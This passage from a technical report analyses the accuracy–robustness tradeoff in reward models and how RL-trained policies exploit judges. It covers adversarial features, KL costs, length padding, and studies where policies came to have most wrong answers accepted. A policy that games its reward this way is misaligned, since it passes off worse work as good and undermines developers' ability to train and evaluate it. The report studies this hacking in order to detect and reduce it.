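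With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $c = 2$, each weak feature has a mean of 0.02 or −0.02, and its sign matches the label 50.8% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is two standard deviations from zero. A judge that predicts the label from the sign of this average is 97.7% accurate, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, which is 0.04 standard deviations, can subtract $2\eta y$ from each weak feature. This reverses the sign of each weak feature's mean and lowers the averaging judge's accuracy to 2.3%. A judge that uses only the strong feature stays at 95% accuracy, because flipping that feature's sign takes a change of more than 1.

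The theorem covers every possible classifier. If its ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its accuracy under this attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, the limit is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 100% ordinary accuracy would have 0%.

To prove this, let $A$ be the classifier's error rate when the strong feature is right, and $B$ its error rate when the strong feature is wrong. The ordinary error rate is $pA + (1-p)B$, which is at most $\delta$. If the attacker reverses the weak features of a good response whose strong feature is right, the result has the same distribution as a bad response whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier therefore gets the good response right only as often as it would have got the bad one wrong. Averaged over both classes, its accuracy under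 attack is $B$ when the strong feature is right. By the same argument, its accuracy is $A$ when the strong feature is wrong. The overall accuracy under attack is therefore $pB + (1-p)A$. Since $p$ is at least one half, this is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the ordinary error rate.

The argument uses the norm ball only to reverse the weak features, and the rest is algebra about error rates. The ball lets the attacker move all 10,000 features of an input at once, in a direction chosen for that input, and the attack assumes that the label stays the same. The change needed per feature shrinks as features are added, because many tiny changes add up, as in the linear example of Goodfellow and colleagues. For $c = 2$, it is 0.4 when $d = 100$ and 0.004 when $d$ is a million.

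Ten thousand features is a realistic number for a reward model. The survey for statisticians by Liu and colleagues lists 4,096 for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and 12,288 for GPT-3. But a reward model computes these features internally from text, so an attacker who can only edit words can't adjust them one by one.

### Evidence from images

Real networks often lose accuracy when developers train them to resist attacks. On small colour photographs, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training at a radius of 8/255 raised accuracy under attack from zero to 41.9% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%. On handwritten digits, adversarial training at a small radius did not lower ordinary accuracy, and even improved it when there were few training examples. That improvement may matter for judges, because comparisons are expensive to collect.

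*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar pattern among 18 image networks, where the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. According to one of its fitted curves, the change needed to fool a network with 80% accuracy is about a third as large as for one with 60% accuracy. The networks also differ in design, so accuracy may not be the cause.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that weak, easily reversed features exist in real data. They define a feature as any function $f$ of the input, scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive, and robustly useful if it remains so under the worst allowed change:

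$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature meets only the first condition. In the artificial task, the attack changes each weak feature's usefulness from about 0.02 to about −0.02.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features carry real information by altering each training photograph slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labeling it with that class. The labels looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these photographs classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also help classify ordinary photographs.

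### Replies to the tradeoff

The main reply is that real image classes may not overlap the way the artificial ones do. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far each image in four datasets was from the nearest image of another class. The smallest distance within the training set of small colour photographs was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual attack radius of 0.031. The other three datasets were also well separated, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images.

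If every two classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust by choosing the class nearest to the input. An image moved by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other. This result does not apply to the theorem's setting, where the classes overlap because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and normal distributions are unbounded.

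This proves that such a classifier exists but doesn't show that current training can find it. Yang and colleagues found that robust methods generalized poorly. On the colour photographs, one adversarially trained network was 99.8% accurate on its training images but only 83.5% on new ones. On photographs of house numbers, adding dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, raised one robust method's ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from the training method.

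For text, whether robustness must reduce accuracy depends on how one measures distance. Edit distance does not separate good responses from bad ones, since the two statements about boiling water differ by only one word. Good and bad responses are separated at the tiny radius of the embedding ball that Tamber and colleagues used, because replacing even one token moves its embedding far outside the ball. Robustness within that ball therefore need not reduce accuracy, but the ball contains no real edits.

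Another reply is that many adversarial examples do not use predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged that such examples exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further and disputes that non-robust features are useful in general. It argues that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

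How much accuracy a reward judge loses in a repair depends on whether the repair fixes a bug or removes a predictive feature. A judge that accepts a lone punctuation mark has a bug. Ordinary responses almost never consist of one, so correcting the judge barely affects its accuracy on them. This may be why the judges hardened by Bukharin and colleagues and by Tamber and colleagues kept their benchmark scores. Removing a feature that predicts quality is more likely to lower accuracy.

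### The same task for a policy with a KL limit

The proof of Tsipras and colleagues' theorem relies on an attacker who can reverse the weak features at will. A policy instead has to make the responses the judge accepts more likely, which increases its KL divergence from the reference policy. The calculation below is original to this report.

Suppose a policy can write only bad responses, with features distributed as in the artificial task, and the averaging judge decides which to accept. With $c = 2$, the judge accepts 2.28% of them. By the formula for the price of a flaw, being accepted every time costs the policy

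$$-\ln 0.0228 \approx 3.8 \text{ nats}.$$

The number of features does not affect the KL divergence the policy needs to always be accepted, because it does not affect how often the judge errs. With $c = 3$, the judge is 99.87% accurate and the divergence needed rises to 6.6 nats. At a limit of 2 nats, the policy could be accepted 69% of the time with $c = 2$ and 40% of the time with $c = 3$. It could also copy the norm-bounded attacker and shift every weak feature by 0.04. With $c = 2$, each shift adds only 0.0008 nats, but 10,000 of them add 8 nats.

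Increasing $c$ changes the data as well as the judge, whereas the theorem compares classifiers on the same data. We therefore keep $c = 2$ and $p = 0.95$ and compare three judges, the last of which combines the strong feature and the average optimally.

| Judge | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under the norm-bounded attack | Price of always getting bad responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95.0% | 95.0% | 3.0 nats |
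| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 3.8 nats |
| Best combination | 99.2% | 9.8% | 4.8 nats |

Under the norm-bounded attack, the least accurate judge is by far the most robust. However, the KL divergence a policy needs to fool a judge increases with accuracy for any yes/no judge that makes errors equally often on good and bad responses. Such a judge's false-positive rate is one minus its accuracy, so the KL divergence needed is $-\ln(1-\text{accuracy})$, whichever features the judge uses.

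Training gives a policy less incentive to exploit the judge if the policy can also write good responses. If half of the reference policy's responses are good and training keeps only those that the averaging judge accepts, 97.7% of the kept responses are good. On hard prompts where only 1% of the responses are good, 70% of the accepted ones are bad. A judge with $c = 3$ would reduce that to 12%. Accuracy on ordinary responses therefore matters most on prompts where the policy usually fails.

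### How the tradeoff returns

The figure in nats assumes that a policy can reweight individual responses freely. Real training mostly teaches habits that apply to many prompts. The bad responses that the averaging judge accepts share only a slight tilt across 10,000 features, which might be hard to learn, while a habit such as writing more is easy to learn.

Suppose a judge learns from comparisons of responses by several writers, and the careful writers wrote longer ones. Half of the good responses in the data are long, but only 10% of the bad ones are. The judge also has a second signal, which gives 84.1% accuracy by itself. Before training, the policy writes long responses 30% of the time, whether they are good or bad. If it learns to always write long responses, its KL divergence from the starting policy is $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.2$ nats, and its responses are no better.

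These invented numbers give the following results for a judge that makes the best use of both length and the second signal, and for a judge that ignores length. Good and bad responses are equally common throughout.

| | Judge that uses length | Judge that ignores length |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the comparison data | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy on the reference policy's responses | 81.3% | 84.1% |
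| Accuracy once every response is long | 77.1% | 84.1% |
| Bad responses accepted, reference policy | 19.5% | 15.9% |
| Bad responses accepted, once every response is long | 42.3% | 15.9% |

Making the judge ignore length lowers its measured accuracy by 2.5 points but removes the exploit. A developer who chose the judge with the higher accuracy on the comparison data would therefore pick the worse reward.

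The problem can also arise when the policy's long responses are better at first, perhaps because they cover more of the question. The judge's preference for them is then correct until training leads the policy to pad its responses.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as robust only relative to a set of allowed changes. Length is robust against one-word edits, which hardly change it, but not against a policy. The weak features in the artificial task are robust against a policy but not against small changes. Hardening a judge against small edits could therefore make it rely more on length, although none of the hardening experiments described earlier tested this.

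*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models with several stages of reinforcement learning, gives a real example. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses. With a 72-billion-parameter one, response length was much more stable, and the policy did best on a chat benchmark that corrects for style. It also scored about 3% higher on competition mathematics. The reward models that scored higher on RewardBench did not always produce better policies.

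### Reward-model accuracy and training outcomes

Several studies have compared judges' benchmark accuracy with the quality of the policies trained with them. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that language models trained with moderately accurate reward models were better than those trained with the most accurate ones. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two judges that had similar scores on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving and the other collapsed.

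The broadest comparison is by Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, with three runs for each pair. A separate reward model supplied the gold score. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain in gold score stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

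Their theory explains why errors of the same size can have different effects. In the simplest version, each response has its own adjustable number, or logit, which sets its probability. Under exact gradient training, the logit of response $y$ changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $V$ is the policy's current average judge score. If the judge misranks two responses but scores both below $V$, training discourages both, so the error does little harm. An error on a very rare response also has little effect for a while, because $\pi(y)$ is tiny. But the probability below which Shang and colleagues can guarantee this shrinks exponentially with training time, so a long run has much less protection.

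An error in the judge's scores can even help. Suppose the best response has a gold score of 1, a much more common one has 0.8, and all others have −1. With a perfect judge, the policy first learns to favor the common response and can then keep favoring it for a very long time. If the judge wrongly gives the common response −1, the policy moves directly toward the best one. Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect with prompts that imposed two requirements, one much easier to meet than the other. Giving half a point for each could teach the policy only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that met both could teach both.

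They also tested a revised accuracy measure that ignores a misranking if the rejected response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain was also below 0.4. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how widely a judge spreads its scores, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) examines. If a judge ranks everything correctly but gives all of a policy's responses nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes differences that are only of scale, so a narrow spread matters more for methods without that step.

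Accuracy predicts results better when the optimization is light. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that benchmark scores strongly predicted best-of-n results across 113 reward models. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family. This difference makes sense because best-of-n stays closer to the reference policy.

### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

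The best evidence in favour of accuracy comes from an experiment that measured it on the policy's own answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on grade-school mathematics against judges that were given the problem and the solution but no reference answer. Wang measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The table shows three judges from the Qwen2.5 family, each used to train a 0.5-billion-parameter policy that initially solved 33% of new problems. An answer counts as accepted if it scores above a threshold that initially let through 80% of correct answers.

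| Judge size | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, hacking tended to be shallower when AUC was higher (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The interval is already wide and should probably be wider, because the combinations share judges and policies. The relation between AUC and how soon hacking began was too uncertain to interpret.

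AUC also did not reflect differences between model families. With the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, two judges had AUCs of 0.702 and 0.697, but late in training one accepted 99% of wrong answers and the other 91%. Even the best judge was not a good reward. No combination raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points at any evaluation, while directly rewarding correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points.

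Wang also measured KL over whole responses, which gives a rough check on the calculation for the artificial task. Hacking reached a fixed early level at 5.0 to 7.3 nats with the 3-billion-parameter judge and at 13.5 to 15.8 nats with the more accurate 7-billion-parameter judge. The more accurate judge took more KL to hack, which agrees with the calculation, but its figure comes from only two runs and a larger policy. An ideal optimizer would have needed far less KL, only about 0.1 nats for the 3-billion-parameter judge if that judge had made errors equally often on every problem.

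These results seem to conflict with *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, where ordinary accuracy did worse than chance at predicting exploitation, but the policies in the two studies exploited different kinds of errors. Wang's policies mostly exploited fluent wrong solutions, which they wrote from the start, so the AUC included those errors. Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited planted strings that ordinary answers almost never contain. Also, the six judges whose ordinary accuracy Lyu and colleagues measured all had balanced accuracies between 93% and 99%, which left little room to distinguish them.

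### Choosing between two judges

When hardening lowers a judge's benchmark accuracy, the developer needs to know where the lost accuracy came from. They can compare the old and new judges' verdicts on the benchmark and look for a feature, such as length or headings, that is more common where only the old judge was right. The feature's share of the reference policy's responses determines how many nats of KL divergence a policy needs to produce it in every response. The developer can then add the feature to some of the policy's responses without improving them, for instance by padding them, and check whether the old judge's scores rise. If the feature requires few nats and raises the scores, the judge's reliance on it is a good candidate for removal, even if benchmark accuracy falls. If the developer finds no such feature, the new judge may simply be worse.

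A short pilot with the old judge gives a more direct comparison. The developer collects gold scores for some responses from late in the pilot and measures both judges' accuracy on them. In the length example, the judges would differ in accuracy by 7 points once every response was long. With 500 regraded responses, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.9 points, so the pilot would very probably identify the better reward, even though the other judge would have scored higher on the benchmark.
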